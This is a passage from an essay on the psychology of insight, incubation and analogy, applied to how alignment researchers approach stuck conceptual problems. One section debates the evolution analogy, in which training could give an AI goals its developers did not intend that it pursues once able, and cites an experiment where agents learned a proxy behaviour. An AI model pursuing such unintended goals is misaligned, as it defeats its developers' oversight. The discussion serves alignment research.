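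Setting the problem aside helped little in experiments where people could not succeed without seeing the problem differently. In Schönauer and colleagues' experiment, people who slept during a break did worse than those who stayed awake during it on the matchstick sum (67% against 91%) and the coins (21% against 42%), but better on the nine dots (37% against 26%). All three differences could be due to chance. Schönauer and colleagues mention one exception, a video game experiment in which people who napped were more likely to get past a level where they had been stuck. But the report of that experiment does not show how well the two groups had done before the nap.

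Bieth and colleagues tried to measure the change of representation itself. Before and after the break, people rated how closely 20 words connected with the riddle were related to each other. Compared with people who stayed awake, those who had REM sleep came to see distant ideas as more closely related, and some obvious but useless connections weakened. They solved the riddle no more often, so their wrong representation of it may have weakened without the right one replacing it.

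Sleep may be more useful for finding connections in memory. *Sleep on it, but only if it is difficult* (2013) reports that sleep helped people solve hard word puzzles but not easy ones, although a later experiment with similar puzzles found no benefit. In *Sleep Promotes Analogical Transfer* (Monaghan, Sio and colleagues, 2015), students who had slept were better than students who had stayed awake at applying solutions they already knew to new problems.

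### Mind wandering

Benjamin Baird and colleagues proposed in 2012 that breaks help because people's minds wander. They asked 145 people to think of unusual uses for everyday objects, then gave them a demanding task, an easy task, a rest or no break at all. People's minds wandered more during the easy task than during the demanding one, and those given the easy task improved by about 40% when they returned to the same objects. They did no better with new objects, so the easy task had not made them more creative in general.

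Later studies cast doubt on this explanation. In three studies published in 2016, Bridget Smeekens and Michael Kane interrupted people during breaks to ask what they were thinking about. People whose minds wandered more did not have more creative ideas afterwards. In 2021 Samuel Murray and colleagues failed to replicate Baird's result in two experiments.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *What's behind deliberation?* that earlier work may have confused deliberate mind wandering with thinking about the task. Someone whose thoughts drift from an easy task back to the original problem is still working on that problem, so it is much less surprising if the break helps.

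### What scientists and mathematicians report

These experiments last a day at most. For longer periods, most of the evidence is what people report about themselves.

Shelly Gable and colleagues published two diary studies of professional writers and physicists in 2019, one with 98 people and the other with 87. Each day, participants recorded their most creative idea, what they were doing when it came and what they were thinking about. About a fifth of the ideas came when they were neither working nor thinking about the subject. Participants rated these ideas no better than the others, but the ideas more often felt like an aha experience and more often got the person past an impasse.

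A diary is much better evidence than a memory from decades earlier, because people write down the ordinary ideas too. Still, it cannot show that leaving the desk caused the ideas. Whether a fifth is a lot depends on how much of their time these people spent away from work and thinking about something else. If it was more than a fifth, ideas came less often per hour during that time than during the rest. The study also does not show how soon the same people would have got past the impasse if they had kept working.

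The evidence on dreams has the same problem. Ritter and Dijksterhuis (2014), in *Creativity*, describe a study by Deirdre Barrett in which college students tried to dream about a real problem, such as their homework. Within a week, half had dreamed about it and a quarter had a dream that contained an answer. There was no comparison group of students who did not try, so we can't tell how many would have found an answer that week anyway.

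Mathematicians' own stories are more vivid but harder to interpret. Poincaré said an important idea about a class of functions came to him as he stepped onto a bus, while he was thinking about something else. The idea that solved the alignment problem of assigning probabilities to unproved statements came on a walk to work. People remember and retell such stories because the ideas turned out to be right. They rarely write about the times they set a problem aside and no idea came, or when a sudden idea turned out to be wrong.

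The stories also don't show what would have happened if the person had kept working at the desk. Poincaré had worked hard on the problem before he got on the bus, and he thought this work was necessary. He may have been close to solving it, in which case the idea might have come the next morning at his desk.

### Breaks from a problem that takes years

Someone who has worked on a problem for five years has slept on it more than 1,800 times without solving it, so another night's sleep or free weekend is unlikely to achieve much. The experiments give no reason to expect more from naps taken while holding a bottle that wakes the sleeper when it falls. A researcher can still choose when to take a longer break, how to prepare for it and what to do during it. No experiment has tested these choices on problems that last for years, so the advice that follows is inferred from experiments on shorter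 problems.

The best time to take a break is probably after reaching an impasse. Breaks help more after longer preparation, and in Seifert's experiment a cue didn't help people who had not yet got stuck. The feeling of being stuck is a poor guide, and a better sign is that new attempts repeat old ones in different words. A researcher who still has a promising idea should usually try it before taking a break.

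Before setting a problem aside, it makes sense to write down what is missing in a form that would help the researcher recognise it if it turned up by chance. A note such as "I need a way to tell these two kinds of AI apart when they give the same answers" is easier to connect to a finding in an unrelated paper than fifty pages of notes. If Patalano and Seifert's result holds outside the laboratory, it also helps to limit the number of problems left open this way. A researcher with a long list could reread it from time to time instead of relying on memory.

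The evidence on whether the break should be restful or demanding is too contradictory to be much use, but there is a better case for choosing work with different content. If breaks help because wrong ideas fade, a closely related problem may keep those ideas fresh. Breaks might instead help because people come across something useful, in which case a new subject offers more to find, although most of it will be irrelevant. Switching to another serious project also means the time is not wasted if no idea comes, which matters a good deal when the expected benefit is small.

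The return to the problem is also worth planning. Most people presumably begin by rereading their notes, which reminds them of all the ideas that failed. Forgetting those ideas may help, so there is a case for first writing out the problem from memory and working from that version for a few days. The notes are still worth reading afterwards, because the new approach may be one that has already failed.

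## When does an analogy from another field help?

A useful idea may turn up by chance during a break, but a researcher can also look for one by asking whether somebody has already solved a similar problem. Psychologists call this analogical transfer, and they call the solved problem the source and the new one the target.

Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection is a famous example of an analogy that helped. Farmers change a breed by choosing which animals reproduce, and Darwin used this as a model for how species change in the wild. The comparison didn't explain what determines which animals reproduce in nature. He found an answer in another source, Thomas Malthus's theory of population, which describes people competing to survive. But success stories like this don't show how often analogies help or how people find good ones.

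### The tumour and the fortress

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a problem devised by Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that no surgeon can remove. Strong rays would destroy the tumour, but also the healthy tissue on the way to it. Weak rays would harm neither. How can a doctor use the rays to destroy only the tumour? One good answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at the same time, so that they are strong only where they meet. About 10% of people think of this unaided.

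Some students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but the dictator inside has mined them. A force large enough to take the fortress would set off the mines, but small groups can pass safely. The general therefore splits up his army and sends small groups down different roads to arrive at the same time.

In the first experiment, Gick and Holyoak told the students to use the story as a hint. All ten who read it thought of the converging rays, compared with none of the ten who had no story. In a later experiment, students memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones, supposedly for a memory test. Of the 12 who were then told that one of the stories might help, 11 solved the tumour problem, compared with 3 of the 15 who got no hint. Probably only one of those three had noticed the connection. The students without the hint recalled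 as much of the story as the others, so they hadn't forgotten it.

*Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer* (Holyoak and Koh, 1987) summarises the typical results of such experiments. About 10% of people solve the problem without the story, 30% after reading it, and 75% once someone tells them to use it. Since 10% would have succeeded anyway, perhaps only 20% use the story on their own initiative, which psychologists call spontaneous transfer. *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* (Bauernschmidt) also found that the hint made a significant difference.

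Someone who understands both problems still has to do three things. They must retrieve the source from memory and notice that it is relevant, map its parts onto the target, and adapt its solution. The mapping here is fairly simple:

| In the story | In the medical problem |
| --- | --- |
| The general | The doctor |
| The army | The rays |
| The fortress in the middle of the country | The tumour inside the body |
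| A large force sets off the mines | A strong ray destroys healthy tissue |
| One small group is too weak | One weak ray does nothing |
| Small groups arrive along different roads at once | Weak rays arrive from different directions at once |

Adapting the solution takes a little more thought. The description of the medical problem includes nothing like the roads, so the solver has to realise that rays can enter the body from many sides. It is also less obvious that a doctor can divide a ray than that a general can divide an army. Duncker found that people thought of this solution more often when he wrote "particles" instead of "rays". Even so, most people manage the mapping and the adaptation once they have the hint, so the main difficulty is retrieving the analogy.

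Analogies can also transfer bad solutions. In another version of the story, the general digs a tunnel under the mines. Although the problem rules out an operation, eight of the ten students who read this version suggested operating or pushing a tube through to the tumour, as did five of the ten who read no story. In a different experiment, 28% of students without a story suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 2% of those who had read about the divided army. A good analogy can therefore cause fixation, so it makes sense for researchers to write down their own ideas before borrowing an analogy.

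### What makes people notice a source

In *Schema induction and analogical transfer* (1983), Gick and Holyoak tried to make a single story easier to use as an analogy by having people summarise it, by stating its principle, or by adding a diagram. None of this helped much. Reading two stories with the same solution and describing how they were alike did help. The second story might be about a fire chief who has a ring of people throw buckets of water at a blaze all at once. Comparing the stories presumably draws attention to the idea they share, converging forces, and away from details such as armies and buckets.

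Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, showed that comparing the stories helps people solve the problem. Of 19 students who compared two such stories, 47% then solved the tumour problem without a hint. Another 19 read and summarised both stories without comparing them, and 16% solved it.

This advantage did not last. When Catrambone and Holyoak had students fill in an unrelated questionnaire for half an hour before they saw the tumour problem, 11% of those who had compared stories solved it without a hint. After a week's delay, 7% did. Both rates are about what one would expect from people who had read no story. With a hint, the totals rose to 71% and 47%, which suggests that many students still remembered the stories well enough to use them.

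A change of setting can also hinder transfer. In a 1986 experiment by R. M. Spencer and Robert Weisberg, an experimenter presented the stories, but for some students a course instructor presented the tumour problem as a class demonstration. After six minutes, these students showed no spontaneous transfer, and students who stayed in the same setting showed only a little.

Catrambone and Holyoak eventually got spontaneous transfer after a week's delay and a change of setting, but only by giving participants a lot of help that a researcher with an unsolved problem wouldn't have. They used three stories instead of two, asked detailed questions that drew attention to the solution, and reworded the tumour problem to emphasise what it had in common with the stories.

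Holyoak and Koh's own results look far more encouraging. Some of their students had studied the tumour problem and its solution in a psychology course three to seven days before coming to the laboratory, where they read about an expensive light bulb with a broken filament. A strong laser could mend the filament but would break the glass, and a weak laser would do neither. Without a hint, 81% of these 21 students suggested using several weak lasers, compared with 10% of students whose textbook did not cover the tumour problem.

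The problems resemble each other much more than either resembles an attack on a fortress, because lasers are similar to rays. The setting had also changed less than it might seem, since both the course and the experiment belonged to psychology. Holyoak and Koh then tested which kind of resemblance matters. Another 62 students read one of four versions of the light bulb story before trying the tumour problem. The tool was either a laser or ultrasound, which is less like a ray. The obstacle was either fragile glass, which corresponds to the healthy tissue, or simply that no single machine was strong enough:

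| Version of the story | Solved without a hint | Solved in total, after a hint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laser, fragile glass | 69% | 75% |
| Ultrasound, fragile glass | 38% | 81% |
| Laser, machines too weak | 33% | 60% |
| Ultrasound, machines too weak | 13% | 47% |

A familiar-looking tool helped people notice that a story was relevant to their problem, but it didn't help them apply the story once they knew it was relevant. An obstacle shared by the story and the problem helped them do both. People therefore tend to overlook sources from other fields, even when those sources would be just as useful as closer ones.

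Animating a diagram may also help. In 2001, Pedone, Hummel and Holyoak found that people seldom used a still diagram of converging arrows unless told to, but used an animated version more often without being told.

### Comparing problems while stuck

Most of these methods improve how people learn the source, so they are of little use to a researcher who learned economics or biology years ago and now wants to know whether anything in it applies to an alignment problem. In 2007, Kenneth Kurtz and Jeffrey Loewenstein instead had some students compare two problems while trying to solve them. One was the tumour problem, and the other was about putting out a burning oil well when no single hose is large enough. The students matched up the parts of the two problems and looked for one strategy that would solve both.

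| What students did | Solved the tumour problem |
| --- | --- |
| Read the fortress story, then tried the tumour problem | 15% of 79 |
| Compared two solved stories, then tried the tumour problem | 41% of 76 |
| Read the fortress story, then compared two unsolved problems | 54% of 71 |

Remembering the fortress doesn't explain all of this gain. In two follow-up experiments, 27% and 34% of students solved the tumour problem by comparing the unsolved problems, without having read any story. Kurtz and Loewenstein had also told everyone who compared the problems that the same strategy would work for both, a hint that a researcher doesn't have.

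Minervino, Olguín and Trench (2016), in *Promoting interdomain analogical transfer*, repeated the experiment with similar results. Comparing the tumour problem with one that had a different structure, about weighing an asteroid with a scale that is too small, did not help. In a second experiment, students who had to invent a problem with the same structure as the tumour problem were more likely to remember and use the story. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) found that comparing two cases can also help people recall examples from their own experience, including some from years earlier.

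Inventing a parallel problem takes little effort, so it is worth trying on a research question, though nobody seems to have tested it there. For the shutdown problem, a parallel might be a consultant who should do good work but not try to influence how long the client keeps them on. Comparing the two may remind the researcher of how firms write contracts, which economists have studied in detail. But a researcher who gets the problem's structure wrong will look in the wrong place.

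It may also help to solve or study related problems beforehand. Bieth, Kenett and colleagues (2024), in *Changes in semantic memory structure support successful problem-solving and analogical transfer*, gave people pairs of riddles with the same underlying trick. In one pair, the trick is that somebody who seems to be in a real situation is playing a game. The more people's sense of how the first riddle's concepts were related changed while they worked on it, the better they tended to do on the second. This is only a correlation, and everybody learned the first answer before trying the second riddle.

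### Where scientists find their analogies

Analogies are prominent in the history of science, which is odd if people rarely notice useful sources. In *How scientists think*, Dunbar studied this by spending a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories and recording their weekly meetings. He counted an analogy whenever a scientist used knowledge of one thing to explain or change an idea about another. He found 99 in 16 meetings. Forty compared two things within the same organism, such as two forms of HIV, 57 drew on a different organism, and only two came from outside biology.

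The scientists used both of these distant analogies to explain something to colleagues. In one, a scientist compared a chance laboratory result to a monkey typing Shakespeare. They used the nearer analogies to explain things too, but also to form hypotheses (23 times), design experiments (21) and fix experiments that had gone wrong (10).

They also had ways around the retrieval problem. When they drew analogies to the same organism, they mostly remembered a specific experiment, usually one from their own laboratory. For 31 of the 57 analogies with other organisms, they entered the sequence of a gene they did not understand into a computer database, which returned similar genes with known functions. This method searches by structure, so it doesn't depend on anyone remembering the right gene.

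Alignment researchers have no such database, because nobody has a standard way to write down the structure of a conceptual problem. They can ask specialists in other fields, and an AI model with broad knowledge may be able to suggest sources for analogies. Near analogies are also especially reliable in biology, because similar genes often have a common ancestor and similar functions. Conceptual problems that look alike may share no underlying structure.

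Dunbar's counts do not show which analogies led to discoveries, and four successful laboratories in one field are a small sample. But his work also suggests why the popular picture is different. The scientists he interviewed after meetings rarely remembered the analogies they had used. Someone who later writes about a discovery may add a vivid comparison to explain it, and readers may mistake that comparison for the source of the discovery. Dunbar points out that historians have questioned two of the best-known examples, Rutherford's comparison of the atom to the solar system and the snake that supposedly showed Kekulé the structure of benzene.

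Dunbar and Blanchette report in *The in vivo/in vitro approach to cognition* that scientists often chose analogies for their structural similarity, not just their surface similarity, unlike the people in many memory experiments. This may be partly because the scientists were looking for their own analogies, while the people in the experiments had to notice one that an experimenter had chosen. Knowledge of the field probably matters too, since an expert can tell which features of a problem are important.

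According to xcorr's *How real science labs work* (2014), Dunbar advised scientists to make both "local and regional analogies" when they run into problems. In his recordings, these would roughly be comparisons within an organism and between organisms.

### Do distant sources give better ideas?

Distant analogies might still be worth the trouble if they lead to better ideas on the rare occasions when people use them. *Do the best design ideas (really) come from conceptually distant sources* (Chan, Dow and Schunn, 2014) tested this on OpenIDEO, a website where people propose solutions to social problems such as electronic waste and list the examples that inspired them. The study examined 707 proposals for 12 problems and used a computer model of the topics in each text to measure how far the examples were from the problem. An expert panel had shortlisted 110 of the proposals.

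Proposals based on nearer examples did better. When a proposal's examples were on average one standard deviation further from the problem, its odds of reaching the shortlist were about a third lower, though the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 51%. Proposals based on the most distant examples did about as well as those that cited none. The University of Pittsburgh's *Where’d You Get That Great Idea?* concludes that people who need inspiration shouldn't just talk to "random people".

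That reading is reasonable, but it does not rule out that a carefully chosen distant source could help. One of the distant examples for electronic waste was about the emotional value people give to their relationships and possessions, which is not obviously an analogy for the problem at all. The computer model measured differences in topic, so it could not distinguish sources that share a hidden structure with the problem from sources that share nothing with it. Contributors may also have cited near and distant examples for different reasons, and a panel may prefer ideas it can easily understand.

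Earlier experiments on designers had mixed results. Chan and colleagues found only four that had at least 18 people in each group. Distant sources had an advantage in two of these but not in the other two. One experiment suggested that a moderate distance is best. Chan and Schunn (2015) mention that similarly mixed results in research on combining concepts may be because distant combinations make ideas more unusual without making them better.

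For someone stuck on a conceptual problem, this favours starting with neighbouring fields. Decision theory, economics and the study of animal learning all deal with agents that respond to incentives, so a method from one of them probably needs less adaptation than one from a field like metallurgy. After years of work, though, people have often tried these fields already, so a distant source becomes more likely to help.

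### Evolution and the goals of an AI

The best-known analogy in alignment concerns where an AI's goals come from. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, but few people want this above all else. They want things like food, sex and status, which used to lead to surviving children. With contraception, people can have sex without having children, and many do. If training an AI is like evolution, an AI might also end up wanting something that merely went along with success in training, and pursue it once it has the means:

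| Evolution | Training an AI |
| --- | --- |
| Natural selection | The training algorithm |
| Passing on genes | Scoring well in training |
| Human desires | The AI's goals |
| The world of early humans | The situations used in training |
| The modern world | Use outside training |

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues used this example to explain how training could produce an AI with goals of its own. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put more weight on it. They argue that current methods would almost certainly give a very powerful AI goals that its developers did not intend.

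Quintin Pope objected in 2023 that this argument compares the wrong things. Evolution shapes genes, which determine how the brain learns and what it finds rewarding. The brain's connections then form through experience, whereas training adjusts the connections in an AI's network directly. Pope therefore thinks that learning within one person's lifetime is a better analogy. Nobody grew up among early humans and then moved to a modern city. People who like ice cream learned to want it by eating some and finding it rewarding. On this view, developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad behaviour.

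Steven Byrnes made a related objection in 2021. He expects people to write the learning algorithm of a future brain-like AI, whereas evolution had to find the brain's algorithm by blind search. If he is right, the part of evolution's work that matters most to the analogy would have no counterpart in AI development.

One reply is that the lifetime version also has a gap between reward and goals. Someone who knows that a drug would be intensely rewarding may refuse to try it because they care about other things. So rewarding a mind for something does not guarantee that it will want exactly that, or want reward itself. This reply seems right, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Yudkowsky and Soares's. People's goals are much more closely related to what they found rewarding than to the spread of their genes, and many people turn out reasonably kind.

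Another objection, which Jacob Cannell made in 2023, is that humans are a success by evolution's standard because there are eight billion of them. Defenders of the analogy answer that people had few ways to separate their desires from reproduction until recently, and that birth rates have fallen in many countries as those ways became available. Both sides describe the history accurately, but they disagree about which period corresponds to a very capable AI, and the history of evolution can't settle that.

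Soares also uses evolution to argue that an AI's abilities could suddenly improve, as human abilities did within a few thousand generations, while its good behaviour fails to keep up. Pope attributes the human leap to culture. Earlier animals lost most of what they had learned when they died, until people began to pass it on. AI developers already keep what a model learns, so he does not expect a similar leap. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replied that Pope himself names developments that might cause one, such as AI systems that do AI research.

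This argument has gone on for years partly because the evolution analogy supplies a conclusion but no method. The fortress story suggests a method that anyone can check using only facts about rays and tissue, so if the method works, the differences between armies and rays don't matter. The evolution analogy is used to predict what future AI systems will want. Until such systems exist, the prediction is only as strong as the similarity between evolution and training, and each side can choose an analogy that suits it. Someone more optimistic might prefer dog breeding, in which people deliberately selected for friendliness and mostly got it.

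The analogy becomes more useful when researchers test its conclusion in an experiment. In a 2022 paper, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained AI agents on a simple video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level, and rewarded them for reaching it. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. The agents had learned a behavior that merely coincided with success in training, and this result doesn't depend on any claim about evolution. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, which the analogy would not have suggested. The experiment doesn't show how often larger models learn the wrong goal, but researchers can run similar tests on them.

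Other analogies in alignment do supply methods. Byrnes's plan to copy human social instincts uses the brain as a source of designs, and arguments about betting suggested how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Researchers can examine either method in its new setting, whatever they think of the original comparison.

Even a weak analogy can raise a good question at the point where the mapping fails, as Darwin's did when he found nothing in nature that corresponded to the farmer. In the evolution analogy, nothing in evolution corresponds to the AI developer. Nora Belrose and Pope have stressed that developers can read and change every connection in an AI's network, while Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody understands most of what those connections do. How much a developer can achieve by looking inside a network and changing the training in response is a question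 about AI, and evolution offers no evidence on it because it never had anyone in that position.

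## Can a solver tell when an idea is right?

Anyone with a new idea about a stuck problem has to decide whether it deserves months of work. Some ideas come with an Aha experience, a feeling of sudden and confident understanding that makes the decision seem easy. Psychologists long took this feeling as a mark of true insight. They usually discarded wrong answers without studying them, so they knew little about how often the feeling accompanies wrong ideas.

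### How often sudden ideas are right

Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues (2016), in *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions*, ran four experiments with short puzzles. In one, people saw three words, such as "crab", "pine" and "sauce", and looked for a word that combines with all of them ("apple"). Otto writes in *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They’re Probably Right* that people had 15 or 16 seconds for each puzzle and pressed a button when they had an answer. They then reported whether it came by insight or by deliberate reasoning.

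Insights were more often right in all four experiments. Ellis, Robison and Brewer (2021), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving*, found the same with more than 400 people. Strickland, Wiley and Ohlsson (2022), in *Hints and the Aha-Accuracy Effect in Insight Problem Solving*, list further results and add their own on matchstick sums:

| Task | Right, with an Aha | Right, without one | Source |
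| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anagrams | 98% | 92% | Salvi and colleagues |
| A word that fits three others | 94% | 78% | Salvi and colleagues |
| Phrases hidden in the layout of words | 79% | 63% | Salvi and colleagues |
| Objects in scrambled pictures | 78% | 42% | Salvi and colleagues |
| A word that fits three others | 63% | 38% | Ellis and colleagues |
| Another kind of word puzzle | 38% | 19% | Ellis and colleagues |
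| Magic tricks | 57% | 37% | A 2016 experiment listed by Strickland and colleagues |
| Matchstick sums, no hint | 76% | 59% | Strickland and colleagues |

The matchstick difference was not statistically significant, but it is as large as some of the others and comes from only 46 people. The sixth row is a better reason for caution, because most sudden answers to that puzzle were wrong, even though they were right twice as often as other answers.

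Salvi and colleagues think people become aware of an insight only once the unconscious work behind it is complete, whereas people who reason deliberately can stop early and guess. The timing of errors fits this explanation. In the word puzzles, 34% of answers given in the last five seconds were wrong, compared with 10% of earlier ones, and most of the late errors came from deliberate reasoning. John Kounios, one of the researchers, therefore advises people who need a breakthrough to wait for an insight.

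Ross and Vallée-Tourangeau object that the comparison is biased towards insight. Suppose two people each solve six puzzles out of ten. The first waits for insights and leaves the remaining four blank, while the second guesses at them and gets them all wrong. The first person's answers are 100% right and the second's 60%, although both solved the same number. Waiting for an insight that never comes doesn't lower this score, but a researcher could lose years to it.

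Puzzles with one short answer also make it easy to be both certain and right. A solver can check in about a second whether "apple" goes with "crab", "pine" and "sauce". Many people have probably made this check by the time they report an Aha.

Ross and Vallée-Tourangeau used riddles instead, because a riddle can have a wrong answer that seems to fit. On a scale up to 100, people gave right answers an average Aha rating of 46 and wrong ones 28. But when the analysis included people's certainty, it had a standardised effect of 0.59 on the rating, while being right had an effect of only 0.09. In a second experiment, ratings of right answers rose from 44 to 50 after people learned they were right. The feeling seems to be mostly a form of confidence, so a researcher should not count it as further evidence for an idea they already feel sure of.

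In *What about False Insights?*, Danek and Wiley (2017) showed 70 students videos of magic tricks and asked how the magician did them. This is a little closer to research, because several explanations can seem to fit and nobody told the students whether they were right. The students' Aha ratings averaged 67 out of 100 for right explanations and 52 for wrong ones. But 417 of the 1,124 wrong explanations (37%) were rated higher than the average right one.

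The students gave only 654 right explanations. If about half of those came with an Aha stronger than the average for right explanations, the strongest Aha experiences accompanied about 330 right explanations and 417 wrong ones. In that case, a strong Aha was more likely to accompany a wrong explanation than a right one, because wrong explanations were so common.

Wrong ideas are presumably even more common on a stuck problem. Suppose that one idea in 20 is right, and that a strong Aha accompanies half of the right ideas and 37% of the wrong ones, roughly as with the tricks. Out of 1,000 ideas, 25 right ones and about 350 wrong ones would come with a strong Aha, so the feeling would raise the chance that an idea is right from 5% to only about 7%. Experts' Ahas may be more accurate in their own field than students' are with magic tricks, but they would have to be far more accurate to show whether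 an idea is right.

An Aha feeling may not show that a solver has abandoned a wrong approach. Wiley and Strickland Miller (2026) tested this in *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments* by giving 377 students four puzzles about moving sticks or coins. They asked each student for the first move they thought of, to see who had started with the wrong approach. Aha ratings were highest when the first move was already right. On the two matchstick sums, right answers that followed a wrong start got no higher Aha ratings than wrong answers did. Some students may have changed their approach before reporting a first move, but the results suggest that people partly judge an Aha by how pleasant and easy the solution felt. A correct idea that follows years of wrong ones may therefore not feel special.

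### When the feeling misleads

An Aha can even make an unrelated claim seem truer. In *The dark side of Eureka*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020) gave 300 people statements in which one word was an anagram. As Warren (2019) describes in *Eureka moments have a “dark side”*, half of the 26 statements were false, such as one placing the Cocos Islands in Indonesia (they belong to Australia). People had 20 seconds to unscramble the word and then judged how true the statement was. They rated statements as truer when they had solved the anagram, and truer still when the solution came with an Aha, even if the statement was false.

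The causation could also run the other way, since people who already believe a statement may find its missing word more easily. A larger experiment in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* helps with this. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022) recruited 3,000 people to rate claims that nobody can prove or refute, such as "Free will is a powerful illusion". They randomly assigned some people to solve anagrams and others to just read the claims. The anagram group rated the claims as truer on a 12-point scale (6.6 against 5.8 in the first half of the sample, 6.8 against 6.2 in the second). However, the analysis left out many people in that group, for instance because they solved nothing, so the two groups may not have been quite alike.

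A follow-up with more evenly matched groups gave a similar result. People who solved the anagram as part of the claim rated it 6.9 on average. Others solved the anagram separately, waited ten seconds and then saw the claim. Their average was 6.0, the same as for people who rated the claims before solving anything. The experiment doesn't show whether the wait or the separation made the difference. Waiting a day before judging an idea takes little effort, but it can't be counted on to remove the effect of an Aha that the idea itself produced.

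Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, deliberately caused false insights, which are wrong answers accompanied by an Aha. They had 150 students study a list of related words, such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling", and then solve anagrams. One anagram looked like a scrambled "gardener" but was actually "endanger". Students had false insights on 37% of misleading anagrams like this one and on 7–9% of the others. They rated false insights almost as strong as correct ones, at 5.8 against 6.1 out of 10. Students had no time limit and could have caught the "gardener" mistake by counting letters, since "gardener" has two Rs and "endanger" has one.

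Knowing about false insights does little to prevent them. *The illusion of insight* (Grimmer, Tangen and colleagues, 2023) reports that a simple warning to some of the 255 participants made no difference, and that a detailed explanation of the trick used to induce false insights reduced them only slightly. A researcher who has read this evidence should not expect to be much less vulnerable.

People also defend wrong ideas that felt like insights. *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty* reports an experiment in which participants saw the correct solution and marked their own answers. Sometimes they marked a wrong answer as right. Their average Aha rating was 3.3 in those cases, compared with 2.4 when they admitted the mistake. This is a good reason to have someone other than the solver check the answer.

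### Nine predictions

Confidence can also come from having no alternative. In *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”*, Raymond Arnold, who runs planning workshops, describes an informal exercise with Baba Is You, a puzzle game that people normally learn by moving things around to see what happens. Arnold asked players to write down a complete plan for a level before moving anything, with a probability for each step, and to try to solve the level on the first attempt. They had to guess how anything unfamiliar might work.

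Three junior alignment researchers did this, each alone with Arnold. Two were new to the game and got through the first levels before reaching a harder one. The third had played before and began near where he had left off. Each studied the level and said it looked basically impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true. They gave that assumption a probability of about 70% and carried out a plan that relied on it, which failed because the assumption was false. Each player then found another assumption that seemed necessary, gave it about 70% as well, and failed again, then repeated this a third time. All nine predictions were wrong, and Arnold mentions only one adjustment, when one player went down to 60%.

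If the probabilities had been accurate and the predictions independent, all nine attempts would fail about once in 38,000. The predictions weren't independent, because each person made three about one level. But even counting only each person's first attempt, all three would fail only about 3% of the time.

Every level has a solution, so if a level really is impossible without a certain assumption, the assumption must be true. The players reasoned this way, but they called a level impossible when they had only failed to think of another way to solve it. The first failure proved this, since the level still had a solution, yet they were almost as confident the next time.

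In research, the problem may have no solution, which makes the argument even weaker. Arnold connects the exercise to Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that people defend a doubtful alignment plan by saying everyone is doomed if its assumption is false, so they may as well assume it is true. If nothing would help when the assumption is false, it can be sensible to choose a project that relies on it, but that doesn't make the assumption any more likely.

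Arnold's girlfriend ran a similar exercise with another group of young people, some of whom were 90% sure of plans that failed. Arnold later ran a group that included more experienced people in AI safety, several of them pessimists, and he thinks it did better overall. One person got the plan right on the first attempt. Another failed but had given the plan a suitably low chance of working. A third gave each of three attempts about a 50% chance. All three failed, and the player was surprised each time by what went wrong, despite having expected surprises. Three plans with a 50% chance each will all fail one time in eight, so the estimates may have been reasonable, but the player came away shaken and unsure whether long-term planning works at all.

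This evidence is anecdotal, despite the numbers. The groups were tiny and there was no control group, so people outside alignment might do just as badly. The later group may have done better because of its experience, its pessimism or luck. Arnold designed the exercise, ran most of it and is the only person to have reported it. He acknowledges that puzzle games are deliberately counterintuitive, and it is unclear whether skill at them has anything to do with research. The exercise is most useful as an example of how someone can go from "I need this to be true" to "this is probably true" in a few seconds.

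A commenter on Arnold's later post, *Skills from a year of Purposeful Rationality Practice* (2024), thinks players can tell when a solution is right. In their experience, a false solution to a level always breaks some known rule, while the right one satisfies every requirement at once and the player can recognise it before trying it. That may well be true of the game, where most of the requirements are on the screen. But researchers don't know all the requirements of a conceptual alignment problem, so an idea can satisfy every one they have thought of and still fail.

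Another commenter replies by citing the mathematician John Nash, who believed that aliens were recruiting him to save the world. Nash said he took these ideas seriously because they had come to him in the same way as his mathematical ones.

### Checking an idea without a quick test

A player finds out within minutes that a plan has failed. Someone with a theory of how to align a far more capable AI may not learn whether it works until such an AI exists, when it could be too late to correct the theory. Arnold points out that researchers who experiment on current models get quick results, but cannot be sure that these will apply to much more capable ones. Theorists get little feedback of any kind. He concludes that "we are guessing" when it comes to good judgement about this work.

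Researchers have some substitutes for a quick test, but nobody seems to have measured how well they work on conceptual alignment problems.

A proof replaces the feeling that an idea works with steps that other people can check. Grimmer and colleagues mention Yitang Zhang, who made a breakthrough on the gaps between prime numbers. He said he realised at once that his idea would work, but needed months to prove it. He was right, but other mathematicians had no reason to rely on his certainty until they could read the proof.

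Even published proofs can be wrong. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. Software can now check each step of a proof, which largely removes this risk. But checking the steps, by software or by hand, doesn't show whether the theorem is about the right thing, which was Thorstad's objection to Thornley's shutdown theorems.

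**Counterexample search.** Heawood exposed the mistake in Kempe's proof by drawing a map on which the method failed. A single counterexample refutes a general claim, and it is often much easier to find than a proof. Researchers can also search for one without a complete theory, so they can test ideas that are still too vague to prove.

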